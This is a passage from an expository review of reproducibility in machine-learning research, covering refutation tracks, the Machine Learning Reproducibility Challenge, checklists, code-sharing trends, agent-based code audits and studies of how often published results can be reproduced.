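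Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, showed that the two numbers came from different tests. For condensation, the attacker had to judge every image in the collection, about half of which were in the original training set. For the baseline, the attacker had to judge only the random 1% and an equal number of other images, which is far easier. An attacker can't detect images the model never saw, so even the best attack on the baseline would have an expected advantage of only 2% on the full collection. When they ran the full test on the baseline, the advantage fell from 92.8% to 1.6%. Condensation's 1.06% had a margin of error of 1.20 points, so the condensation paper had no evidence that its method was more private than the baseline.

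Carlini and colleagues also pointed out that other researchers had already used DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, to build models that were more accurate than the condensation model (64% and 66%, against 59%) and came with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. They criticised the award paper's own privacy proof for assuming a kind of training that is already private.

The award paper disclosed that it had changed the attack setting "a little bit" for the baseline. It also reported that, on the easier test, a version of condensation that started from random images did about as well as the baseline. This problem was therefore visible in the manuscript, unlike the missing sharpening step in Veinwise.

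*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes this dispute and several others. An influential OpenAI paper gave a formula for how much a model's output shifts when it keeps only the best of several answers. The paper presented the formula as exact, but it is only an upper bound. Later studies relied on it, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to recheck those studies. The paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible, but readers can learn this only by piecing together scattered online comments.

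Some of the cases are disagreements about assumptions. A paper in *Nature* and several conference papers warned that generative models would quickly degrade as they trained on the output of earlier models. Critics replied that these studies discarded all the real data at each step, and that models trained on a more realistic mixture of real and generated data barely degrade. Some of those critics also wrote the track proposal, where they acknowledge that each of its anecdotes probably has two sides.

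Authors can correct a conference paper for a limited time. ICML accepts revisions until a deadline after the conference, and NeurIPS allows minor changes for a short period. After that, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, no way to attach a correction and no power to make authors withdraw. NeurIPS's 2026 handbook allows the conference to revoke a paper's publication status for breaches of its code of ethics, but this doesn't help with honest mistakes.

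Retraction is fairly common elsewhere. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) analyses 46,087 retractions by ten scientific publishers and notes that more than 10,000 papers were retracted in 2023. Its sample doesn't include the publishers of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The evidence that retractions are rare at those conferences therefore comes mostly from the experience of researchers such as Schaeffer and colleagues, who call voluntary withdrawal after acceptance "culturally abnormal" in machine learning.

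Papers could contain many errors even if few were retracted. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 accepted main-track papers. At the rate Bianchi and colleagues found for NeurIPS (30.8%), about 1,600 of them would be flagged for a potentially serious mistake. Some of those flags would be false alarms, and most of the real mistakes would call for a correction rather than a retraction.

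### The case for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to publish critiques of earlier papers in a separate track. Each critique would go through peer review, with the criticised authors taking part, and the conference would link it to the original paper. Reviewers would favour rigorous evidence against the central claims of influential work and reject nit-picking.

The main argument for the track is that reviewers have only a few weeks, while finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes longer. Some flawed papers will therefore always be accepted, and people who find the flaws later have no good way to tell others. Comments on OpenReview get little attention, and social media tends to favor whoever has more followers. Even a critique published in a respected outlet may not reach the right readers. The online journal *Distill* published a reply to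 a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), and the reply has 2% as many citations as the original.

The track would also accept critiques of results that reproduce perfectly but don't support the paper's conclusion, as with the hidden sharpening step in Veinwise.

Researchers can already submit critiques to the main tracks, but some say that reviewers undervalue them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers complains that reviewers accept his group's evidence about the limits of neural networks and then reject the papers for not offering a solution. He quotes an ICML reviewer who kept a negative recommendation because the authors had not suggested how to overcome the problem they had found. This is one group's account of its own rejections, and the editor in that case also wanted a more thorough investigation. Still, the organisers of NeurIPS's reproducibility track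 agree that the field's usual standard of novelty doesn't easily reward this kind of work. For 2026, NeurIPS let authors label a main-track submission "Negative Results", but warned that the bar would be high.

Opponents of a separate track can point to critiques that have succeeded without one. In an award-winning 2021 paper, researchers re-evaluated more than 16 prominent publications on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. They found that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of the criticised work was already up to six years old, and that the field had wasted time and money on it.

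Others might fear that the track would attract feuds, and critiques can also be wrong. One team claimed that Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence against adversarial examples, was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues would address these problems by making review stricter and giving the original authors more say. But the reviewers would presumably come from the same overworked pool, and would often have to judge a dispute about experiments without repeating them. The stronger reason for the track is that readers of the original paper could at least find the dispute.

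### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Some of what the proposal asks for already exists. Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at ICLR 2018, inviting researchers to pick a paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened. Universities built courses around it. According to *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023), most participants that year were students. They could use the original authors' code, though the organisers encouraged them to do more than rerun it. The challenge received 74 reports, down from 102 the year before, and accepted 45.

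NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains how the organisers tried to make reproducibility work more rewarding. They moved publication to TMLR in 2023, held a separate conference at Princeton in 2025 and then secured an official track at NeurIPS 2026. They also came to see reproducibility as a matter of degree, and now encourage studies that test a paper's specific claims in new settings. TMLR must accept a study first, and the MLRC committee then mainly checks that it fits the track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* says these papers are not part of the NeurIPS proceedings.

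The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists the 16 papers it accepted, which their authors are due to present in Sydney on 10 December 2026. One of the two Outstanding Paper Awards went to Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch for a critique of min-p, a way of choosing a language model's next word. They first released it as a sample submission for their proposed refutations track. Its success suggests that a good critique can now be presented at a major conference, at least if its authors are persistent.

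Sixteen papers are very few beside the 5,290 that NeurIPS accepted to its main track in 2025, or about one for every 330. The real coverage is thinner, because the MLRC considers studies of work from any leading machine-learning conference or journal since 2025. There is also some duplication, with two pairs of teams each examining the same paper. Participants choose what to reproduce, so their success rate wouldn't be a reliable estimate for the whole field anyway. (A 2026 event at ICML used AI agents to repeat accepted papers on a much larger scale.)

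### Letting the community verify code

*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) proposes letting anyone check a published paper's results at any time. A volunteer would choose a paper, repeat its experiments and send a report to the journal or proceedings that published it. The report would list the claims tested, compare the new results with the originals and link to the code. If reviewers accepted the report, the publisher would put a badge on the original paper with a link to the report. Each paper could earn at most one badge for a rerun and one for a reimplementation. López-Moreno and colleagues hope this limit will steer volunteers towards papers that nobody has checked.

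A report that contradicted the paper would also go to reviewers, and the original authors could respond. If the reviewers confirmed the discrepancy, the publisher would link the report to the paper and consider a correction or retraction. This may be the most useful part of the plan, because readers of a paper like Doc2Vec's would no longer have to search the internet for warnings.

López-Moreno and colleagues want publishers to run the system because outside websites can disappear. Papers with Code, a popular site that linked papers to code and benchmark scores, disappeared in mid-2025. Volunteers had contributed many of its links, and some of that information is permanently lost.

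The two badges would differ greatly in value. Veinwise could earn the rerun badge, but a volunteer who rebuilt it from the paper alone would have good reason to file a negative report. The plan therefore requires volunteers to declare that they worked independently, and it doesn't count code that an AI agent merely translated from the authors' own. Neither badge would reveal the leakage in the photographs. López-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, citing a common graph-learning benchmark whose wrong values affected six years of research.

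Volunteers may also favor famous papers, submit fabricated reports to collect badges, or lack the computers to repeat work from large companies. A partial verification would earn nothing, even if it took months. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which one journal invites volunteers to verify five to ten papers over six months and records how much time the work takes.

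## Reproducibility checklists and shared code

Volunteers can rerun a paper's experiments only if its authors have released the code. Since 2019 the large conferences have encouraged authors to release it. Most of these conferences have also introduced a reproducibility checklist, a form on which authors state what their paper reports about its experiments.

### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

NeurIPS was the first large conference to use a checklist. Pineau and colleagues explain that authors had to complete it when they submitted a paper and again when they sent in the final version. They answered yes, no or not applicable to each item. The items included how they had split their data, which hyperparameters they had tried and how much their results varied.

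For 97% of submissions, authors said they had clearly described their method, and for 87%, they said they had defined the statistics they reported. But for 36%, they said that error bars, which show how much a result might vary, did not apply to their results, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical.

The obvious weakness of these checklists is that authors fill them in themselves. The Veinwise authors could honestly tick "yes" for a clear description of their method without noticing that they had left out the sharpening step. Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of the answers as an open question, and only 34% of reviewers said the answers had helped them evaluate a paper. A "no" is also typically not grounds for rejection, according to NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026).

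The programme's other main part was the policy of asking for code from accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. The policy was not compulsory, and authors had until the final version to comply. Authors reported providing code with about 40% of submissions, and reviewers confirmed it for 71.5% of those. Of the final versions, 74.4% came with code, compared with fewer than half of accepted papers the year before. The rise from 40% to 74.4% partly reflects which papers were accepted, because the first figure covers all submissions and the second covers only accepted papers.

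In a survey after the reviews, reviewers reported that code had been available in 5,298 cases. They had looked at it in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315, about a quarter of the 5,298. In 3,881 other cases, they said they had wanted code but had none.

### Ten years of code sharing

The best evidence on the longer trend comes from *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026). The researchers gave a language model the text of all 56,800 papers that five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) published from 2014 to 2024. For each of the 52,328 papers with experiments, the model recorded which of seven things the authors had provided: code, open datasets, the data split, pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in near-English), the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings. The researchers also labelled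 160 papers by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs well.

| Share of papers with experiments | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 13% | 69% |
| Open dataset | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |

This is a big change, and it happened while the number of papers grew tenfold. (Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible, but they infer this from a small earlier study and did not run any code.)

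However, a link to code may not lead to working code. Hicsonmez and colleagues tried to download the code for every paper at five conferences. For NeurIPS 2024, they could copy a repository, the online folder that holds a project's files, for 65% of papers, but only 51% of papers had any code for training or testing a model. Some of the other repositories contained only a short introductory file, and a "code coming soon" notice can stay on a page for more than a year.

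Their report of a fall in code sharing in 2025 needs some qualification. By their counts, the share of papers with training or testing code fell from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025 at the computer-vision conference ICCV. From 2024 to 2025, it was nearly flat at ICLR and NeurIPS and rose slightly at ICML. Training code, counted separately, became less common at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS it fell from 47% of papers to 36%. Authors may therefore increasingly be releasing enough code to use a model but not enough to rebuild it.

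### Whether checklists caused the rise

Coakley and colleagues reasoned that if checklists work, papers should improve faster after a conference adopts one. For each of the seven items at each of the five conferences, they fitted one straight line to the years before the checklist and another to the years after it, then compared the slopes. (ICLR has no checklist, so they used 2022, when it introduced an optional reproducibility statement.) The slope increased in 15 of the 35 comparisons. If each slope were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of at least 15 increases would be

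$$\sum_{k=15}^{35}\binom{35}{k}\frac{1}{2^{35}} \approx 0.84,$$

so this result gives no sign of a general benefit.

At each conference, the share of papers with a code link was already rising by between 4.5 and 5.7 percentage points a year before the checklist or statement was introduced. At NeurIPS, the share rose by 5.0 points a year before the checklist and 4.9 after it. Researchers were evidently becoming more open anyway, and the same change in attitudes may have led to the checklists.

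Checklists may still have had some effect. Descriptions of hardware improved faster at all five conferences afterwards, most of all at NeurIPS, where the rate rose from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year. Five of the seven slopes increased at NeurIPS (all but code and open datasets), but with only seven items, that could easily be chance.

Coakley and colleagues also could not control for authors choosing conferences according to their requirements. Someone who dislikes checklists might submit elsewhere, which would improve a conference's figures without changing anyone's habits. Many researchers submit to several of these conferences, so a checklist at one may affect papers at the others. The method would miss a sudden jump in the year a checklist arrived, because the jump would fall between the two lines. ICML had only two years of data after its checklist, and a share that has already reached 91%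 cannot keep rising quickly. It is fair to conclude that most of the rise in shared code would have happened without checklists, but not that checklists have no effect.

### What the released code contains

Rerunning someone else's experiment requires instructions, the right software libraries and permission to use the code. In *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) looked for signs of these in 1,008 repositories linked from ICML 2024 papers. About 95% had an introductory "readme" file, but only about half had a licence. GitHub, which hosts most of this code, lets people view and copy a project without a licence but not use it in other ways.

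Only 39.2% of the repositories had one of the two standard files that list the libraries a program needs, even though authors can generate either with a single command. Some authors list the libraries elsewhere, so the share of repositories that list them at all is probably higher. Few repositories had automated tests, which check that the code still works after a change. Wolter and Veeramacheneni examined the repositories as they stood in 2025. A file's presence also doesn't show that its contents are correct.

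Iversen, Nasri and colleagues compared papers with their code in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They took a random sample of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers with experiments and found retrievable code for 87. Their system, AuditOwl, uses a language model to search each repository for the code behind each of the paper's claims. It then makes a second pass to try to refute what it found in the first.

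AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did, though there were also bugs and serious faults of method. For only 8% of the papers did it locate code that produced every result it traced. (With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%.)

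Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings, from 30 papers. They judged 1.7% to be incorrect and 10% to be incorrect or trivial, so the findings are usually right. The check doesn't show how many problems AuditOwl missed. Failing to locate the code for a result is also weaker evidence than a confirmed bug. Still, this kind of audit could have caught the hidden sharpening step in Veinwise.

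People who have trouble with code on GitHub can post a public report, called an issue, on the project's page. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected issues for papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026, and used a language model to pick out the ones about reproducibility. They found 7,553 such issues, covering 1,149 of the 12,686 accepted papers.

More than half of the reports described what Li and colleagues call a "silent wrong setup", in which the program doesn't crash but its configuration differs from the paper's or the released files don't fit together. A user who doesn't compare the code closely with the paper may never notice.

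Popular projects attract many reports and untried projects attract none, so these numbers do not establish a failure rate of 9%. Users may also report only the first problem they meet or fix it without telling anyone, and sometimes the mistake is their own. Users or authors had closed 4,286 of the reports, but only 150 of those included a clear correction to the code.

Li and colleagues also asked AI agents to predict the complaints from the paper and code, without running anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed up to ten problems per paper, at a cost of about $1.26. For 89.7% of the ICLR papers, at least one was related to a problem a user had reported, and for 59.7% at least one matched exactly. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 produced an exact match for 50.7% of papers. The agents had more trouble predicting crashes late in a run and wrong final numbers, which often appear only when somebody runs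 the program.

### The argument against requiring code

Some authors have practical reasons for not sharing data or code. Hospital records may be private, and a company may regard its software as a trade secret. Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors with private data add results on a public dataset. They also note that most industry authors at NeurIPS 2019 reported providing code by the final deadline, and that industry papers had a higher acceptance rate than academic ones.

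In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) argue that open code is valuable, but that conferences should not force authors to submit it because this could make research less reproducible in the long run. By "reproducible" they mean that an independent team can get the same qualitative results, and they regard work that can be repeated only with the original code and data as ineffective science at best.

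They argue that without shared code, anyone who wants to use a method must rebuild it from the paper. If nobody can, the method doesn't spread, and the authors have a reason to find out what they left out. Methods that do spread have therefore been rebuilt successfully, and more people understand them. When code is available, people can adopt a method without understanding it, and the authors can leave awkward details out of the paper. A reviewer may run the code, see that it works and not notice that it does something different from what the paper describes.

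Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential method that represents words as lists of numbers. Researchers studied it for years using the original code or direct translations of it. According to Raff and Farris, six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the code follows different steps from those in the paper. They believe the field would have been better off if word2vec's authors had never released the code, because other researchers' failed attempts to rebuild the method would have forced the authors to correct the paper.

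Their other example is Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. Many people have rebuilt it successfully, but neither the paper nor the code explains where its default settings came from. Researchers later found that other settings could work much better. This shows that code can fail to fill a gap in a paper, but not that releasing the code did harm.

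The word2vec example can also support the opposite conclusion, because anyone could compare the public code with the paper. Without the code, people who failed to rebuild the method might have blamed themselves, and the authors could have ignored them. Raff and Farris reply that reading code is harder than reading good prose, which is true, but AI agents have since made it much easier to compare code with a paper.

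Raff and Farris admit that they lack good evidence for their claim and aren't sure how to test it. The evidence for sharing is also imperfect, but there is more of it. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced a much larger share of papers with code and data than of papers with data alone, though their sample was small. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. That may be because better-resourced teams share more often, but it suggests that other researchers find the code useful.

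AuditOwl's results support part of the objection. Papers often don't match their code, so authors may well be leaving details to the code. The better remedy is to require both a full description and the code, and to have someone compare them. Raff and Farris also want conferences to give reviewers clear rules for judging reproducibility, which would be worthwhile whether or not code is required.

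### Conferences that check the code

A few conferences have tried to verify what authors submit. In 2022, AutoML-Conf, a conference on automating the design of machine-learning systems, recruited special reviewers to do this. In *Introducing Reproducibility Reviews*, its chairs, Hutter, Guyon and colleagues, explain that existing incentives reward authors for moving on to their next paper. They wanted to make reproducible results a condition of publication.

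The chairs planned to give each submission one reproducibility reviewer to verify the checklist answers. The reviewer might install the software and repeat the authors' steps, using saved intermediate results where a full run would take too long. Results should match exactly with the same seed and be similar with different seeds. Authors could fix problems before the decision. They didn't have to tidy their code, as long as it ran and came with instructions. The chairs expected these reviewers to be fairly junior, because they thought repeating an experiment shouldn't require a PhD.

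Checking artifacts doesn't always raise standards. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four leading computer-security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with artifacts, and only 44% of those ran successfully. The conferences' artifact evaluation committees produced no statistically significant improvement in how many papers had artifacts or how many artifacts worked. At most conferences this evaluation is optional and happens after acceptance, so skipping it doesn't hurt a paper's chances of being accepted.

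STAI-X 2026 made its check compulsory and used AI agents to do much of the work. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe how this worked for its 36 accepted papers:

1. For every table and figure with experimental results, the authors stated which command produced it, how long that took, how closely a new run should match and what they could not share.
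2. An agent spent up to 30 minutes on each of the 133 tables and figures, comparing the code with the paper and running it where possible.
3. A second agent reviewed the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to do anything. Human reviewers had to approve each request.
4. The authors replied or corrected their files, an agent checked again, and human reviewers decided whether to close the matter. A paper with an unresolved problem could not appear in the proceedings.

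The agents produced fresh results for 48 of the 133 tables and figures. They judged that 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks needed no action, for example because the authors had already said that the data were private or the run would take hours. Three successful checks did need action. In total, the reviewers sent authors 20 requests about ten papers, for problems such as missing code, errors and differences from the paper. They eventually closed all 20, although some results were never fully reproduced. A paper could therefore pass this audit without all its results being reproduced, as long as no known problem was left for its authors to fix.

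Dong and colleagues repeated the first audit three times on the ten papers that had received requests, with and without a completed form. The agents flagged 58% of results for action when they had the authors' answers and 72% when the form was blank. Some of this reduction is surely helpful, because authors can explain a limitation that looks like a mistake. But authors can also use their answers to persuade an agent to drop a fair complaint, so it is sensible that people made the final decisions.

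### When nobody can rerun the experiment

A 30-minute check is of little use for a model that took weeks to train on thousands of processors. Private data or a secret model can also make a rerun impossible. Pineau and colleagues point out that other teams rebuilt AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, and BERT, a language model, within months of their release, but few researchers have the money to do that. In 2026, two groups proposed checks that would not need the model or the training data.

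Hicsonmez and colleagues want authors to submit the records that their software already keeps during training, such as how the error fell over time. Reviewers would check that these logs match what the paper reports. In a second stage, authors would also submit the model's answers on the test set and the short program that scores them. For Veinwise, the answers would be a list of 4,000 predicted diseases. A reviewer could run the scoring program, without seeing the model, and confirm that 3,700 were correct.

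Five experienced reviewers tried the second check on two examples. The simple one took about five minutes and the complicated one 45 minutes to an hour. The conference would publish the outcome beside the paper. Authors could ask for an exemption, for instance because a benchmark's organisers keep its correct answers secret, but they would have to justify it.

This would catch typing errors and faulty scoring programs. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest author could still forge the list of answers, and that logs cannot rule out leakage. Veinwise would also pass the checks, because its score is genuine even though its comparison with the baseline is unfair.

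Keita and Homan are more concerned about forgery. They want conferences to require a signed record showing that the numbers in a paper came from a particular run, so that the author cannot later change or deny them. They have built a tool called K-Veritas, which authors start together with their training program. It records what the program prints, which code files it used and how heavily it used the processors. It condenses this record into a 64-character code, which would change if anyone altered even one character of the record. An independent service signs the code with a key that the author never has. The training data stay on the author's computer.

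In symbols, let $R$ be the true record of the run, and let $R^*$ and $\sigma^*$ be the record and signature that an author presents. The system is secure if

$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Verify}(R^*, \sigma^*) = 1 \ \text{and}\ R^* \neq R\right] \leq \varepsilon_{\text{sig}} + \varepsilon_{\text{hash}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{sig}}$ is the chance of forging a signature and $\varepsilon_{\text{hash}}$ is the chance of finding two records with the same code. Both are practically zero, so a false record should almost never pass.

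This guarantee covers only changes to the record. An author could still write a program that prints invented numbers while keeping the processors busy, or tamper with the operating system so that K-Veritas records false information. They could also do many runs without K-Veritas and then record a favourable one. Keita and Homan accept this, but argue that cheating would take real effort, whereas an author can now fake results with just a text editor.

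How much this matters depends on how common fabrication is. Keita and Homan cite surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, but these cover scientists in general. In machine learning, there is much better evidence of incomplete code and honest mistakes than of fabrication. A signed record would help with some of those too. For example, comparing it with the public code would have revealed that Veinwise had released the wrong script.

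Keita and Homan propose making records voluntary at first and compulsory after three to eight years. They suggest having several independent signing services and treating their verdicts as advice, so that whoever runs them doesn't have too much power over what counts as legitimate science. Conferences could adopt the scoring check much sooner, because it needs only a file of predictions and a short program.

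## How often people can reproduce published results

Repeating an experiment can take weeks, and few people have measured how often it works. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers on reproducibility from 2017 onwards. Only about one in six focused on whether another team gets the same result with new code or new data. Researchers who want a success rate therefore tend to cite the same three studies, the oldest of which did not cover machine learning.

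### Finding and building the code

In 2012 the computer scientists Collberg and Proebsting thought they could defeat a method in a recent security paper, and asked its authors for the code. They got no reply and tried to rebuild the method, but the paper used a variable it never defined. The authors' university could not find a confirmed copy of the code, and asked for $2,263.66 to search for the authors' emails about it.

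To learn how common this was, they collected 601 papers, mostly from 2012, from eight ACM conferences and five ACM journals for *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (2016). They excluded papers that needed unusual hardware or had no code behind their results. For the rest, student assistants looked for the code in the paper and on the web, and emailed the authors if that failed. One assistant then had 30 minutes to build the program, or turn its source code into something a computer can run. If that didn't work, another assistant could take as long as necessary.

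The assistants found and built the code for 32.3% of the papers within 30 minutes, and for 48.3% with unlimited time. The figure rises to 54.0% when it includes programs that the authors said would build with reasonable effort. Missing code counts as a failure in all three figures, so none of them is a success rate for shared code, although Coakley and colleagues cite the 48.3% as if it were.

Collberg and Proebsting tested whether code would build, but did not compare its results with those in the papers. The Veinwise code would pass their test even though it gives 91.1% instead of 92.5%. They also asked authors whether the published code was the version used for the paper. Of the 177 who answered, 83.1% said yes and 4.5% said they could no longer supply the right version.

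Even whether a program builds turned out to depend on who was trying. Other computer scientists invited volunteers to recheck the results, and *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”* lists 34 programs that built after the assistants had failed to build them. The volunteers confirmed only two failures. However, the volunteers chose which programs to recheck, and some authors may have fixed their code after reading the assistants' notes, so this does not show that nearly all the reported failures were mistakes.

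### One person and 255 papers

Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to rebuild the methods in 255 machine-learning papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the original code. He counted an attempt as successful if his code confirmed at least three quarters of a paper's claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. He was lenient about large speed-ups. If a paper claimed that a method was 700 times faster and he measured 300 times, he accepted the claim.

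Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were related to whether he could reproduce it. Readability had the strongest relationship. He graded it by how many times he had to read the paper before he had a complete implementation, and he reproduced all 45 papers that needed only one reading. This measure is partly circular, because people reread a paper when they are having trouble with it.

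Raff reproduced papers more often when they gave their hyperparameters or explained how they were chosen, and when they had more tables. He reproduced papers less often when they had more equations per page or were mainly theoretical. Papers with detailed pseudocode, or with none, were reproduced more often than those with a terse list of steps that kept referring to other parts of the paper. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, though he had access to one.

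Raff's success showed no clear relationship with a paper's conference or journal, its year, or whether its authors had released code (which he had not read). He remarks that the lack of a trend over the years could mean either that there is no reproducibility crisis or that there has been one for decades.

With 26 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one or two features would probably look important by chance. After a standard correction, which divides the threshold by 26, eight of the ten features that passed remain significant, but the numbers of tables and equations do not. Raff tested each feature separately, so the results cannot show which ones matter independently of the others. He did not record why attempts failed, but from memory he blames unclear notation, missing steps and missing settings, and says he rarely suspected that a result was false.

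The most quoted detail of Raff's study is that he reproduced far more papers when their authors replied to his emails. He emailed authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied (85%) but only one of the 24 whose authors did not (4%). Hicsonmez and colleagues describe this as reproducibility rising to 85% when authors help, but these 50 papers were not typical. He reproduced 23 of them (46%), compared with 139 of the other 205 (68%), which suggests that he mostly emailed when he was stuck. Replies very likely helped, since they could supply a missing step. But authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying.

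Raff chose the papers, wrote the code and judged the results, and each role affected the 63.5% success rate. He wanted many of the methods for his own software library. Some were so widely used that he could learn them from lecture notes as well as from the original paper. He also excluded any paper if he had seen the authors' code before reproducing the results, even if he opened the code because he was stuck. Excluding those papers instead of counting them as failures would raise the success rate.

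His results also depended on his skills. He could not reproduce any papers on fairness or on Bayesian methods, which use probabilities to describe unknown quantities, but he does not conclude that those fields are unreliable. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), an article for the online magazine The Gradient, he calls his rate a lower bound because specialists might succeed where he failed. Gundersen and colleagues think the rate is probably too high, because the papers he tried covered a narrow range and rebuilding one method is good practice for the next.

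Raff's records offer little support for the point about practice, since his success did not depend on the year he first tried a paper. Otherwise both sides can be right, because the rate probably underestimates how many of those 255 papers somebody could reproduce and overestimates how well an ordinary researcher would do with an ordinary paper.

### Thirty highly cited papers

In January 2018, Gundersen and colleagues selected the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They rejected eight of the 30 because they could not get the data or hardware. Of the remaining 22, seven had public code and data, and 15 had only public data. Where code existed, the team reran it and filled in missing parts. Otherwise, they wrote the program from the paper. They did not contact the authors, and they worked on each paper for at most 40 hours.

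| Outcome | Code and data | Data only | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Partial success | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Failure | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| No result | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Papers attempted | 7 | 15 | 22 |

The team at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data (86%) and five of the 15 with data only (33%). If code made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of papers with code would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The gap in full successes is more convincing, because the equivalent figure is about 0.4%. With data only, the team had to write the program itself, which is usually harder than rerunning one. The gap therefore shows that code makes a result easier to obtain, but not that results with code are more often true.

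Gundersen and colleagues also counted a paper as a "full success" if every experiment they finished agreed with the original, even if they left others unfinished. They defined an experiment as one run of one method on one dataset. For one full success, they finished only one of ten experiments. For XGBoost, a popular method that combines many simple decision rules, they finished two of four. They finished every experiment for only one of the six full successes, and that paper had only one experiment.

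A paper counted as a partial success if some of the finished experiments agreed with its results and others did not. For one such paper, the team finished eight of 68 experiments, and only one agreed. For another, they finished all 46, and about three quarters agreed. This second paper has far more support than the one rated a full success on a single experiment, but it has the lower rating.

All five attempts without a result involved papers that had shared only data. The team ran out of time on three and could not work out from the text what to do for the other two. One of the three was the disputed Doc2Vec paper, but the team never finished an experiment, so the attempt does not help settle the dispute. Counting all five papers as failures gives the 33%, while leaving them out gives five successes in ten, or 50%. The lower figure is more useful for judging whether 40 hours will be enough,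 but neither measures how often the original results were wrong.

Gundersen and colleagues also looked for the causes of failure and counted 20 kinds of problem. Five papers named a dataset that did not match the version online, and four did not say how they had split the data. None of these papers was even partly reproducible. Poor documentation of code seemed not to matter as long as people could read the code, but the evidence for this is weak because such problems can appear only in papers with code, and nearly all of those succeeded anyway. The team also fitted a statistical model that used the 20 problems to sort the 22 papers into successes and failures, but with almost as many problems as papers, a model can fit well by chance.

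These rates are hard to apply to current research because the papers are old. They came out before the main conferences had reproducibility checklists, and the team had to replace old software libraries they could not get. Both factors would make the rates too low for today. The rates could also be too high, because highly cited papers may be better than average and many recent experiments need far more computing power. The sample also ranged well beyond the work now common at NeurIPS, including a search method modelled on bee colonies.

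### The estimate for 2024

Despite these problems, Coakley and colleagues used the two rates to estimate how many AI papers are reproducible. In their survey, about 64% of the experimental papers from 2024 had both a link to code and an open dataset, and another 27% had only an open dataset. They multiplied each share by the matching success rate and added the results:

$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.64.$$

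The answer happens to equal the share of papers with code and data. The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. Coakley and colleagues assumed that the two success rates didn't change, so the whole increase comes from more sharing.

The 86% comes from seven papers and the 33% from 15, so both are very uncertain. Coakley and colleagues used Wilson intervals, a standard way to find the range of true rates that fits a small sample. For a success rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ attempts, the 95% limits are

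$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Six successes in seven attempts give a range of 49% to 97%, and five in 15 give 15% to 58%. Using both lower limits and then both upper limits, the estimate becomes

$$0.64 \times 0.49 + 0.27 \times 0.15 \approx 0.35$$

$$0.64 \times 0.97 + 0.27 \times 0.58 \approx 0.78.$$

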